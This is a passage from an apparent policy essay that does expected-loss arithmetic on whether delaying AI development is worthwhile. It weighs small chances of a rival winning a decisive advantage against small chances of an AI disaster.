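A 0.3 percent chance of losing a decisive advantage adds as much to the total loss as all the ordinary economic loss does. Doubling the share of gains that depend on the newest models would add only 0.15 points to the total, while raising the chance of losing a decisive advantage from 0.1 to 1 percent would add 0.45. So statistics on how slowly firms adopt AI can't settle the argument with someone who thinks there is even a modest chance of a decisive advantage.

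Anyone who counts small chances of Chinese dominance when weighing a delay has to count small chances of AI disaster as well. If a disaster would also cost half of output, then at a 1 percent chance of losing a decisive advantage, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1.3 percentage points (0.65 ÷ 50).

The probability in the table also has two parts. One is the chance that anyone can win a decisive advantage in the period, and the other is the chance that this delay gives that advantage to the rival. If both are 10 percent, the combined probability is 1 percent. The first depends on how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement and on its military uses. The second depends on the size of the lead, and should be much lower when the rival is eight months behind than when it is two months behind. If both countries delay by six months, the second falls almost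 to zero, and little of the cost remains except the 0.15 percent.
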